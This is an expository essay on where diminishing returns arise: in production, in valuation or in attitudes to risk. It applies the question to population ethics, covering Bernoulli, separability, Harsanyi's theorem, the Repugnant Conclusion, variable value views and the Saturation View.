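# Diminishing returns in the utility function and diminishing returns from the size of the world

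## Three places where returns can diminish

Diminishing returns occur when each further unit of something adds less than the one before. An agent's choices can show this pattern either because the agent cares less about each further unit of what it values, or because it cares about every unit equally but further units are harder to produce. The distinction matters for any choice between a sure benefit to a few people and a chance of benefiting many, and it matters most when the world already contains a great many people whom the choice does not affect.

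### Utility and the first curve

A utility function gives each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. For example, a coin flip between outcomes with utilities 0 and 10 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent values it the same as a guaranteed outcome with utility 5.

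Marginal value is what one more unit adds. A function is concave when it rises more and more slowly, so marginal value falls as the number of units grows. An agent with a concave utility function for money turns down a fair bet, because losing fifty coins would lower its utility more than winning fifty would raise it.

The classic example comes from the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, whose Latin paper of 1738 appeared in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). A very poor man holds a lottery ticket with an equal chance of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats, for an average of 10,000. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. If both judgments are right, the ticket's value to a person depends on more than the possible prizes.

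Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. Adding up such gains gives wealth w a utility of log w, up to a choice of units. Two men with this same utility function value the ticket differently if their wealth differs. It is worth about 1,318 ducats to a man who owns 100, and about 9,545 to a man who owns 100,000.

The same holds for a merchant awaiting a cargo worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should insure if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and otherwise should not. Bernoulli added that for someone whose wealth is far greater than the largest possible gain, the relevant part of the curve is almost straight, so the plain average works well enough.

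Economists measure this with −U''/U', where U' is marginal value and U'' is the rate at which marginal value changes. They call it absolute risk aversion; a more neutral name is absolute curvature. For Bernoulli's logarithm it equals 1/w, where w is wealth, so it shrinks as wealth grows.

### From resources to choices

Bernoulli's curve gives the utility of money, which, as he knew, few people value for itself. He defined a person's goods as anything that can satisfy a want. In one of his examples, a rich prisoner has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. He values the second 2,000 more highly than a poorer man would. The prisoner's curve has an unusual shape because of the price of release, so we can't tell from it whether he would value a second year of liberty less than the first.

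It helps to split the path from resources to choices into three stages:

- **Production** turns resources r into an amount n(r) of the final good, which is whatever the agent values for itself, such as flourishing lives. Returns diminish here when the cheap opportunities run out.
- **Valuation** turns that amount into value, v(n). Returns diminish here when the thousandth flourishing life counts for less than the first.
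- **Risk** turns value into the quantity g(v) whose average the agent maximises. Returns diminish here when the agent dislikes gambling with value itself.

The utility of resources is then U(r) = g(v(n(r))). Differentiating twice shows how the stages combine:

−U''/U' = −n''/n' + n'·(−v''/v') + n'v'·(−g''/g')

Each term on the right belongs to one stage, and the later terms are weighted by how steeply the earlier stages rise. Someone who watches the agent gamble with resources can estimate only the total, on the left-hand side. Many combinations of terms give the same total, including some in which a bend at one stage cancels a bend at another.

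Curvature at the production stage is a case of induced curvature, meaning diminishing returns that come from the world, such as from rising costs or the size of the population. Intrinsic curvature is concavity in how the agent values the final good itself. Expected utility theory, as decision theorists usually apply it, has only one function from the final good to choice, so curvature at the risk stage also counts as intrinsic.

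### Value and risk under one function

The merger follows from the way decision theorists measure utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four consistency conditions has a utility function of this kind, fixed except for its zero point and unit.

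The figure of 3/4 could mean either that the traveller finds Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff, or that the traveller finds Bangkok middling and hates lotteries. The method combines how much the traveller likes Bangkok and how they feel about lotteries into one number.

Several decision analysts in the late 1970s and 1980s wanted to separate that number into its components. Bell and Raiffa (1988), in *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion*, considered a person who is indifferent between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $5,000. The gamble averages $2,500, so the person gives up $1,000 on average to avoid it. Some of that may reflect valuing the first $2,500 far more than the next $2,500, which Bell and Raiffa called strength of preference. The rest may be nervousness about uncertainty, which they called intrinsic risk aversion. Their motives were partly practical, because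 analysts often worked out clients' utilities by asking about gambles, which made the clients uncomfortable. Other analysts asked only about strength of preference, then used the answers to guide risky decisions.

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) formalized the separation. In its example, a person is indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight oranges or none. By the usual definition this person is risk-averse, because the gamble averages four oranges. But suppose that going from zero oranges to three matters as much to the person as going from three to eight. Three oranges would then be halfway in value between none and eight, and so would the average value of the gamble. Diminishing value would fully explain the person's indifference, without any aversion to risk itself.

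Dyer and Sarin therefore used two curvature measures, −v''/v' for value and −u''/u' for utility, and attributed the difference to attitude to risk. The curvature of value and the attitude to risk can work in opposite directions. If a person values x units at √x but squares that value when evaluating gambles, their utility is x, so they look indifferent to risk even though neither step is linear.

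It is difficult to measure v without lotteries. One can ask how much money a person would pay for each improvement, but this works only if the value of money does not depend on how much of the other good the person has. One can also ask people directly to compare improvements, but then no observed choice can confirm the answers. John Harsanyi, an economist and defender of utilitarianism, denied that there was anything further to find, because he thought preferences over lotteries should reflect only strength of preference. Daniel Ellsberg and others rejected equating the utility inferred from lotteries with strength of preference. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* provides some field evidence that the two traits are distinct, based on assessments of both in 253 farmers who faced uncertain prices, made in two consecutive years.

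Some theorists took the overlap as a reason to abandon expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for sure to a coin flip between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum. Under expected utility theory, both have the same concave utility function. Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, the second drinker has a linear utility function for coffee and a separate function that puts extra weight on the worse outcomes.

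A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin is further evidence that diminishing utility of wealth is a poor explanation of caution over small sums. Suppose someone maximises expected utility and, at any level of wealth, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Rabin showed that this person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large, which few cautious people would do.

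Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue in *What's in a u?* that expected utility can accommodate both components. They imagine two onlookers who explain a person's concave utility function differently, one by the falling value of each extra unit of money and the other by a dislike of risk. Further gambles over money would not show which explanation is right, but riskless trades could. Suppose there is a second good whose every unit is worth the same to the person. The amount of this good they would accept in place of each sum of money measures how much they value money, without involving any gambles. Any curvature in their choices between gambles that this value does not explain is due to their attitude to risk.

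A firm is the simplest case because it measures success in money. Each extra unit of output may cost more to make, which is a diminishing return in production. The firm may also buy insurance because it is averse to risk, even if it values every dollar of profit equally.

### Two donors

The same ambiguity arises between production and valuation, where it is easier to resolve. For example, suppose two donors, Ada and Carl, both act as if x grants were worth log(1+x).

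To Ada, helping twice as many people is twice as good. But her costs rise, so x grants help only log(1+x) thousand people. Her first grant helps 693 people and her tenth helps 95. Carl works where costs are flat, so each of his grants helps a thousand people, but he values helping n thousand people at log(1+n).

If Ada and Carl are each offered a choice between ten certain grants and an even chance of forty grants or none, both take the ten. Ada does so because ten grants help about 2,400 people, while the gamble helps about 1,860 on average. Carl does so even though the gamble would help 20,000 people on average and the ten grants only 10,000. Each would accept as few as 5.4 certain grants instead of the gamble. No set of choices among grants can distinguish Ada from Carl, because their utility is the same function of the number of grants.

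The example now also includes B thousand people who are already flourishing far away. They are a background population, meaning the lives that exist whichever option the donor takes. The people whose lives differ between the options are the foreground population.

Ada's total becomes B + log(1+x). B is the same in every option, so it cancels and her choices don't change. They satisfy separability, the principle that a chooser can ignore lives the choice does not affect. Carl's total becomes log(1+B+x), and B does not cancel. It moves him to a flatter, straighter part of his curve, where absolute curvature is 1/(1+B+x). He is indifferent between the ten grants and the gamble when there are four thousand people in the background, and he takes the gamble when there are more.

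| People already flourishing far away | Sure grants Ada would accept in place of the gamble | Sure grants Carl would accept in place of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 12.7 |
| 100,000 | 5.4 | 18.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 19.8 |

The gamble averages twenty grants, so with a million people in the background Carl is close to indifferent to risk. He is in the same position as Bernoulli's merchant, with distant lives in place of other wealth. His marginal value has also fallen to about a thousandth of what it was. This doesn't affect how he compares grant-making plans, but it matters a lot if he weighs the grants against a separate aim, such as his own comfort.

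The test works only if the extra people are distant. If another funder had already paid for a hundred grants in Ada's own field, the cheap cases would be gone, her next x grants would help log(101+x) − log(101) thousand people, and she too would gamble. A test for a curve in valuation has to add more of the final good without changing the cost of producing it.

Changing the costs gives the opposite result. If each of Ada's grants helps the same number of people, her curve becomes a straight line and she takes the gamble. If Carl faces the rising costs that Ada had before, his two sources of curvature compound, and with no background population he would now trade the gamble for 2.2 certain grants.

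To locate the curve, we therefore have to compare choices made under different costs and different backgrounds, and even this has limits. Carl changes his mind only because he counts the distant people in the same total as the people he helps. If he counted only the difference he makes, B would drop out of his function and the background test would not distinguish him from Ada, though the cost test still would. The shape of his curve matters too. An exponential curve has the same absolute curvature everywhere, so a background population would not straighten it at all.

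That exception matters especially for the risk stage. Alaoui and Penta prove that if how much of the yardstick a person holds never affects their gambles over money, their attitude to pure risk must be neutral or exponential. A donor with flat costs, a straight valuation and an exponential dislike of risk would be equally cautious under both tests. The cost test would show that the curve lies beyond production, but only riskless comparisons could show whether it belongs to valuation or to risk.

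## The view that value adds up and only the world has diminishing returns

Ada, the donor to whom helping twice as many people is twice as good, holds an additive view: the value of a world is the sum of what each life separately contributes. Her costs rise, but her valuation is a straight line. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, write such views in a general form:

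V(X) = Σ X(w) f(w)

Here w is a level of welfare, meaning how well a whole life goes for the person living it. X(w) is the number of lives at that level in world X, and f(w) is the value of one such life. Adding up f(w) life by life gives the same total. Because f depends only on that life's welfare, a million more lives at level w add a million times f(w), whether the world already has ten people or ten trillion.

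### Three additive views

Total utilitarianism sets f(w) = w, so the value of a world is its total welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism sets f(w) = w − c, where c is the welfare level a new life must exceed to make the world better. Prioritarianism uses an increasing, concave f, so a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone worse off.

Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose 1991 lecture made prioritarianism well known, illustrated it with a parent choosing where to live. In the numbers given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), moving to the suburbs would leave a healthy child at welfare 25 and a sick child at 9. Moving to the city, where the sick child could get treatment, would leave them at 20 and 10. Total utilitarianism favours the suburbs by 34 to 30. Prioritarians can favour the city, but only if f is curved enough. If f is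 the square root of w, the suburbs still come out ahead, by 8.0 to 7.6, but if f is −1/w, the city is narrowly better.

This curve applies within each life. If f(w) = √w, raising one person from 0 to 25 adds 5, and raising that person from 25 to 100 adds only 5 more. But each additional person at 100 adds 10, however many there already are. Parfit compared this to altitude, since people high on a mountain would find it hard to breathe even if nobody lived lower down. Prioritarianism therefore has intrinsic curvature if the final good is welfare, but not if it is flourishing lives.

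On an additive view, each added person at a given welfare level adds the same value however many people already exist, which matters a lot when options differ in population size. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people at welfare 1. One option raises them all to 2, and another adds n new people at 1.5. On total utilitarianism, adding the new people is better once n exceeds about 6.7 billion. On average utilitarianism, a non-additive view that ranks worlds by average welfare, helping the existing people is better however large n is, because adding people at 1.5 can never bring the average up to 2. Additive views tend to give so much weight to preventing human extinction because they don't discount the value of additional people as the population grows.

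### Separability and the ancient Egyptians

Every additive view satisfies separability for the same reason Ada's choices do. A background population adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect how the options rank.

Average utilitarianism violates separability. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) gives the example of ten people at welfare 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5, so adding the one person with a bad life is better on the average view. If the original ten did not exist, adding the two people with good lives would be better.

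Jeff McMahan raised an objection of this kind in 1981, and Parfit gave it its best-known form in 1984. If the ancient Egyptians lived very well, a child born today is more likely to lower the average well-being of all lives ever lived, so the birth is more likely to be bad under average utilitarianism. Parfit objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

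The problem also arises when the same people exist in every option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a rule that multiplies the lowest of three welfare levels by three, the middle one by two and the highest by one. A policy would raise Able from 50 to 54 and lower Baker from 100 to 90. It would not affect Rick, who lives far away. If Rick is at 70, the policy raises the score from 390 to 392. If he is at 10, it lowers the score from 230 to 228. Anyone using this rule would therefore need to know Rick's welfare level before deciding on the policy, even though it does not affect him.

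Separability leads to an additive view if we also accept some standard conditions: it doesn't matter which person has which level of welfare, any two worlds can be ranked, making people better off makes a world better, and tiny changes in welfare don't make the ranking change abruptly.

However, the Egyptians argument does not fully establish separability. As Tarsney and colleagues point out, someone could care about inequality only between people who trade with each other or belong to the same political community. That view violates separability, but it does not make ancient Egypt relevant to having a child. The philosopher Larry Temkin extends the comparison to everyone in the universe. He imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet, and he thinks they should sacrifice more to do so if its inhabitants are worse off than everyone else. Prioritarians can reply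 that the travellers may regret being unable to help people at a lower absolute level, but that the benefit to this planet is worth the same however well off everyone else is.

Another response is to limit which lives go into the average. In 2023 the philosopher Kalle Grill proposed averaging welfare within each generation and then adding up the averages. The ancient Egyptians would then not affect whether people should have children today. But they would still affect whether a woman in ancient Mesoamerica should have a child, even though she couldn't have known they existed. Carl, the donor whose curve covers everyone, faces the same objection, since the people who changed his mind lived far away and never interacted with anyone he could help.

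### Harsanyi's theorem

Separability among worlds leaves open how to gamble. If V is positive, log V ranks worlds exactly as V does, so someone could accept an additive ranking and still maximise the expected logarithm of the total. This would put a curve at the risk stage. A theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955 rules it out when the population is fixed, given three premises:

- What is better for each person under uncertainty satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
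- What is better overall satisfies the same axioms.
- If one prospect is better than another for someone and at least as good for everyone, it is better overall, and prospects that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall. This is the Pareto premise.

It follows that the function whose expected value ranks prospects overall is a sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with an example about fruit. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. Consider two ways of using a fair coin:

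- **Together:** heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts.
- **Separately:** heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Each person has a half chance of getting the fruit they prefer in either lottery, so the Pareto premise makes the two lotteries equally good. Let the outcome in which both get coconuts have value 0. Then half the value of pleasing both people equals half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. If we double both sides, the value of pleasing both equals the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

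Carl's curve fails this test. If he values pleasing n people at log(1+n), the first lottery is worth about 0.55 to him and the second about 0.69. He therefore prefers the second, which is sure to please exactly one person, although it gives neither Ann nor Bob a better chance. To keep his curve, he has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

Some philosophers and economists reject one of the theorem's premises. An egalitarian who dislikes unequal outcomes may prefer the first lottery, because Ann and Bob always fare equally well in it, and so would deny the Pareto premise. Carl has the opposite preference, so egalitarian doubts about the theorem do not support his view. The economist Peter Diamond instead denied that overall betterness must satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

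The theorem applies to choices about how many people to help, not how many to create. Extending it to choices about creating people requires saying what a chance of never existing is worth to a person, which Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, calls the risky existential question. Some answers lead to generalisations of total utilitarianism. The question is harder to answer if existing cannot be better or worse for someone than never existing.

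### Whether utility measures a person's good

Harsanyi thought that his theorem supported total utilitarianism, but the theorem adds up utilities, and a person's utility may not be proportional to their welfare. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome uses the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis" for the assumption that a prospect is as good for a person as its expected welfare. Suppose the goodness of a day is the number of hours someone spends thinking about philosophy. Under the hypothesis, one certain hour is as good as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds this unattractive because the risk might itself be bad for the person.

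If the hypothesis is true, utility is linear in welfare and Harsanyi's theorem yields total utilitarianism. If utility is concave in welfare, the theorem yields prioritarianism. With a square-root function, for example, two people at welfare 5 have a total utility of 4.47, while one at 10 and one at 0 have 3.16. With the same function, a guaranteed 5 is better for one person than an even chance of 10 or 0. Under Harsanyi's premises, inequality between people is therefore exactly as bad as risk to one person's welfare.

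This makes it hard to say what prioritarians and total utilitarians disagree about. If we define amounts of welfare by how much they count in gambles, f becomes a straight line by definition. Broome argues that prioritarians must therefore provide another way to measure welfare, and in *Equality versus Priority* (2015) he doubts that their view is intelligible. Prioritarians could count the smallest improvements in pleasure that a person can notice, or ask how many years in one state are as good as a year in another. But each method needs its own assumptions, for example that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years.

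The economist Amartya Sen and others objected that Harsanyi had shown nothing about welfare in the ordinary sense. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not pick out a single numerical scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi by starting with a utilitarian ranking of riskless options and assuming that it extends to lotteries in a way that meets his conditions. They then prove that anyone else who meets the conditions must rank options by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

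The dispute is about the shape of f. Whichever side is right, the total is a sum over people, so benefiting twice as many people in the same way is still worth twice as much.

### Where additive views put diminishing returns

On an additive view, returns to money often diminish in practice because money produces welfare only through what it does in the world, and each extra dollar produces less welfare than the one before.

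Diminishing returns are best measured for income. Economists describe them with an elasticity, η, where the value of an extra pound to a person is proportional to their income raised to the power −η. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* uses η = 1.0 for British public policy, while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. With η = 1.0, a pound does a tenth as much good for someone with ten times the income. With 1.3 it does a twentieth as much, and with 1.5 about a thirtieth.

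*New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) gives the highest estimate. It combines four methods, including inferences from income tax schedules and insurance purchases, and its confidence interval excludes 1.0. American proposals are similar. An article from Equitable Growth (2025) recommends counting a dollar as five dollars for people with about $14,000 a year after taxes and benefits, and as 20 cents for people with about $140,000. The weight falls 25-fold as income rises tenfold, which implies an elasticity of about 1.4.

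These figures are less certain than their agreement suggests. Hammitt (2026) notes that there is no objective way to compare welfare between people and that every method of estimation relies on strong assumptions, so analysts must use judgment to choose weights. Insurance choices also reflect attitudes to risk, which are hard to separate from the value of money. Total utilitarians can still accept any of these estimates, because the diminishing returns are in how income produces welfare. Prioritarians add further diminishing returns when they turn welfare into value.

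Returns also fall because sensible donors take the best opportunities first. Suppose a million pounds spent on the most cost-effective health programme saves 200 lives, a second million spent on the next programme saves 100, and a third saves 50. A donor who values every life equally will value the third million at a quarter of the first. If another cause offers 80 lives for a million pounds, the donor will switch to it after the second million. A donor can therefore spread money across causes while valuing each additional life as much as the last.

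When another donor would fund the best programme anyway, a gift in effect pays for the next one on the list. If someone else is ready to give a million pounds to the best programme available, the first donor's million saves only 100 extra lives, whichever of the two programmes it goes to. If it goes to the best programme, the other donor funds the next one, and together they save 300 lives instead of the 200 the other donor would have saved alone.

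### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to additive views arises because they make value linear in the number of people. Parfit observed that, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, total utilitarianism implies that some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The table compares lives at welfare 100 with lives at welfare 1.

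| View | Value of ten billion lives at 100 | Lives at 1 needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 1,000 billion | More than 1,000 billion |
| Prioritarianism with f(w) = √w | 100 billion | More than 100 billion |
| Critical-level utilitarianism with c = 5 | 950 billion | No number is enough |

Prioritarianism does worse than total utilitarianism here. It can rank the larger population as better even with a tenth of the total welfare, because more of that welfare goes to people at low levels. Applying a concave f to each life's welfare doesn't help, because as long as f is positive for a life barely worth living, enough such lives will outweigh any finite population.

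Critical-level utilitarianism avoids the conclusion by making f negative for those lives, but it then implies that creating one person in misery can be better than creating many people whose lives are worth living. With a critical level of 5, adding one person at welfare −100 lowers the value of the world by 105, while adding 27 people at welfare 1 lowers it by 108.

Many defenders of the total view accept the Repugnant Conclusion. The introductory article *Population Ethics* gives several of their reasons for distrusting the intuition against it. People have a poor grasp of very large numbers. They may picture lives that are bad, though a life barely worth living is by definition good for the person who has it. They may also imagine having to live in one of the two populations, and so choose the one with better lives.

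Parfit found an argument for the conclusion that does not assume an additive view. It starts with 100 people at welfare 100 and adds another 100 people at 80 without affecting the first group. This does not seem to make things worse. The next step replaces everyone with 200 people at 91. Total welfare, average welfare and equality all increase, so this seems better. The 200 people at 91 would then be better than the original 100 at 100, and repeating the steps eventually leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. Average utilitarians can reject the first step, but only by saying that adding people at 80 makes the world worse.

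Other defenders argue that rival theories face the same problem. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, present proofs that no plausible theory avoids every instance of the conclusion. They think philosophers were misled because they tested theories on only some instances. If they are right, the conclusion is not a special problem for additive views, though additive views still reach it more directly than most.

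Parfit later tried to hold that the value of good lives does not diminish, while denying that any number of lives barely worth living could be better than many excellent ones. Thomas argues that these claims conflict. Let A be a world of many excellent lives, Z a larger world of lives barely worth living, and Y a world with ten times as many people as Z, all with the same kind of life as in Z. Suppose that Y for certain is better than a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of A and a 99 per cent chance of Z. Then A can't be more than a million times as far above Z in value as Y is. If it were, the gamble would be better. But if value does not diminish, a world with a trillion times as many of these lives as Y would be more than a million times as far above Z as Y is, and so better than A.

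One way to resist this argument is to hold that even a minute chance of A is worth more than the certainty of the third world, but this commits one to accepting extreme gambles. The other way is to deny that each extra life adds as much value as the last. This option also appeals to people who think additive views are wrong to favour endless copies of the same good life.

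## The view that extra lives count for less as they repeat or multiply

An extra good life might add less value than the one before because the world already has many people, or because it already has many people living similar lives. Either reason produces intrinsic curvature. Carl, the donor with the logarithmic valuation, values each extra life less for the first reason.

### Variable value views

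Many people think that population growth has more value when few people exist than when many do. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, set out principles that capture this thought. According to Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, Hurka supported it by analogy with endangered species, whose last few members people go to great lengths to save because there are so few of them.

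Philosophers call such theories variable value views. In their standard form, the value of a world X is

V(X) = (average welfare in X) × g(n)

where n is the number of people who ever live and g is a rising, concave function with a ceiling. When n is small, g is close to a straight line, so V behaves like total welfare, as Greaves, in *Population axiology*, explains. When n is large, g is nearly flat, and V behaves like average welfare.

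For example, let g(n) = Kn/(K+n), where K is ten billion. If everyone has the same welfare, one more person adds almost full value to a nearly empty world. The same person adds a quarter as much if ten billion others exist, a hundredth as much if there are 90 billion, and a ten-thousandth as much if there are 990 billion.

This function gives attractive answers in two cases that are problems for simpler theories. In the first, from Parfit, Adam and Eve are the only people, both have welfare 100, and they could create a hundred people at welfare 99. Under average utilitarianism, this would make the world worse, because average welfare would fall to about 99. With the function above, the value of the world rises from about 200 to about 10,100. The second case is the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion lives at welfare 100 have a value of 500 billion, while the total value of any number of lives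 at welfare 1 is at most ten billion.

The second case depends on the ceiling. If g were log(1+n), which is concave but has no ceiling, about 10^1000 lives at welfare 1 would match the ten billion excellent ones.

Variable value views also share some of average utilitarianism's problems. With this g, adding a person makes the world better only if their welfare exceeds n/(K+n) times the existing average. If 90 billion people have an average welfare of 100, the new person's welfare must exceed 90. Adding a billion people at −10 would lower that world's value from 900 billion to about 890 billion, while adding ten billion people at +10 would lower it to about 827 billion. It would therefore be better to add the people with bad lives, an implication philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion.

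In 1987 the philosopher James Hudson applied the ancient Egyptians objection to Hurka's theory, using the example of creating a hermit who would have a good life and never affect anyone else. Hudson thought the objection refuted every compromise between total and average welfare.

Sider showed that it does not, by constructing a theory called geometrism. It ranks the good lives from best to worst, then divides the welfare of the first by 1, the second by r, the third by r², and so on, for some r slightly above 1. It treats bad lives the same way, starting with the worst, and adds everything up. Under geometrism, creating the hermit is always an improvement. The theory also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because if r is 1.1, for example, no number of lives at welfare 1 can be worth more than 11 in total.

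But geometrism gives more weight to people who are better off. Greaves illustrates this with Jim, whose welfare is 100, and Bob, whose welfare is 20. If r is 1.1, their world has a value of about 118. Moving both to 61 would increase total welfare and remove all inequality, yet the value would fall to about 116. Sider did not recommend the theory. He also noted that the Egyptians could still affect how much weight each of two hermits gets.

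In *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) prove that any theory in a large class that includes Hurka's implies the Sadistic Conclusion if it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and meets one further condition. The condition is that adding enough people at a single welfare level to any population makes the result about as good as a world where everyone has that level. Geometrism avoids both conclusions only by violating this condition, because it gives one person at welfare 100 full weight no matter how many people at welfare 1 are added.

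Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, gave the name Theory X' to a view of Hurka's type. Parfit had used "Theory X" for the ideal theory that he failed to find. Ng argued that no theory can meet all of Parfit's requirements, and that Theory X' fails only one, because it can count adding good lives as a change for the worse. He still favoured total utilitarianism for impartial comparisons, because he found the Repugnant Conclusion compelling.

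### Whether variety has value of its own

On a variable value view, a life that exactly copies a million others adds as much value as a unique life with the same welfare. *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a theory on which the two lives add different amounts. It starts by comparing two worlds of the same size. In one, people lead very good lives of very different kinds. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. Forethought thinks the varied world is better.

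Almost all the main theories of population ethics disagree with this view, because they accept both Pareto, applied here to worlds with the same people, and Anonymity. Anonymity holds that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each welfare level.

Suppose three people lead different lives at welfare 90, 95 and 100. By Pareto, raising the first two to 100 while keeping their lives as different as before makes the world better. By Anonymity, the improved world is exactly as good as one with three copies of the best-off person, because both have three people at 100. So the three copies are better than the three original lives. Given fixed resources, theories that accept both principles imply that we should find the kind of life that yields the most welfare per unit of resources and repeat it over and over. This could become possible if people can create and copy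 digital minds.

Forethought offers several reasons to value variety. One is that something seems lost if a wonderful kind of moment never happens because a slightly better kind uses the same resources and fills the whole universe. Another is that someone with an extremely long life would probably prefer many kinds of wonderful experience to endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. If a good way to judge a world is to imagine living through every life in it, the same preference should apply across lives. Forethought also points out that the first person to reach the South Pole seems to have achieved more than the thousandth, and that Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than a replica.

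The intuition that variety matters may have other explanations. Variety helps people explore and learn, so we may value it only because it is useful. A varied future is also a sensible hedge if we are unsure what is valuable. Forethought accepts that both points explain some of the intuition, but doubts that they explain all of it.

A harder objection is that nobody in the uniform world is missing anything. Changing it into the varied world would make some people worse off and nobody better off. The analogy with a single long life may also fail here, because someone who lives a varied life enjoys the variety, but no one lives through all the lives in a world. Anyone who prefers the varied world must accept that a world can be better without being better for anybody. Forethought accepts this, and compares it to the view that the natural environment has value of its own.

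### How the Saturation View works

The theory has five steps.

1. Every experience has a type, which covers its qualities, such as joy, awe or surprise, but not its welfare level. (The theory could also apply to whole lives, but Forethought prefers experiences.)
2. The types form a landscape, with similar types close together.
3. Each good experience adds intensity at its own type, in proportion to its welfare, and may add some at nearby types. Beyond a limited reach, it adds nothing.
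4. A saturation function φ turns the total intensity at each point into illumination. The function is concave and approaches 1 without reaching it, so the first few experiences in a region brighten it a lot and later ones hardly at all.
5. The value of the world is the illumination added up over the whole landscape. Bad experiences go through the same steps separately, and their total is subtracted.

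In symbols,

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

Here I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experience at point s, C(s) is the most value available there, and μ measures the size of regions. The total of C over the landscape is finite, so value has an upper and a lower limit.

Forethought illustrates this with a three-by-three grid in which each cell is a type of experience. Experiences in the centre cell have welfare very close to zero and affect only that cell. Experiences in the other eight cells are stronger, and each spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell touching it, including diagonally. An experience in a corner cell therefore reaches four cells, and one in a side cell reaches six. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x+1).

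Suppose there are red experiences at welfare 3 and 5, a purple one at 6 and a turquoise one at −4. Red and turquoise are corner types, and purple is the side type next to red. Red adds 2 to each of its four cells, and purple adds 1 to each of its six, including all four of red's.

| Cells | Intensity in each | Illumination in each | Contribution to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reached by red and purple | 3 | 0.75 | +3 |
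| Two reached only by purple | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Four reached by turquoise | 1 (negative) | 0.5 (negative) | −2 |
| **Total** | | | **+2** |

The same grid shows why variety adds value. If 72 units of welfare all go to one side type, each of its six cells has an intensity of 12, and the world is worth about 5.5. If the eight stronger types get 9 units each, the world is worth about 7.9. No amount of welfare in a single type could raise the value above 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

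Under this theory, Pareto and Anonymity apply only to comparisons in which the types stay the same. In the argument about three people, raising everyone to 100 is still an improvement, but the step from three different lives to three copies fails.

### Low welfare and long odds

On this grid, lives barely worth living add value only in the centre cell, so any number of them is worth less than 1, while a large, varied population of excellent lives is worth almost 9. Parfit's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion fails for the same reason. On the Saturation View, its equalising step is guaranteed to be an improvement only if the types stay the same, and a population with only faint experiences can't include all the types found in excellent lives.

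This result depends on the assumption that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the landscape, which Forethought calls low-welfare confinement. Forethought gives the assumption some independent support by arguing that a bicycle ride can be barely pleasant but a flash of creative insight cannot. It also acknowledges that one may adopt the assumption because it leads to plausible verdicts, including the rejection of the Repugnant Conclusion. To the extent that the assumption is adopted for this reason, the theory presupposes those verdicts instead of explaining them.

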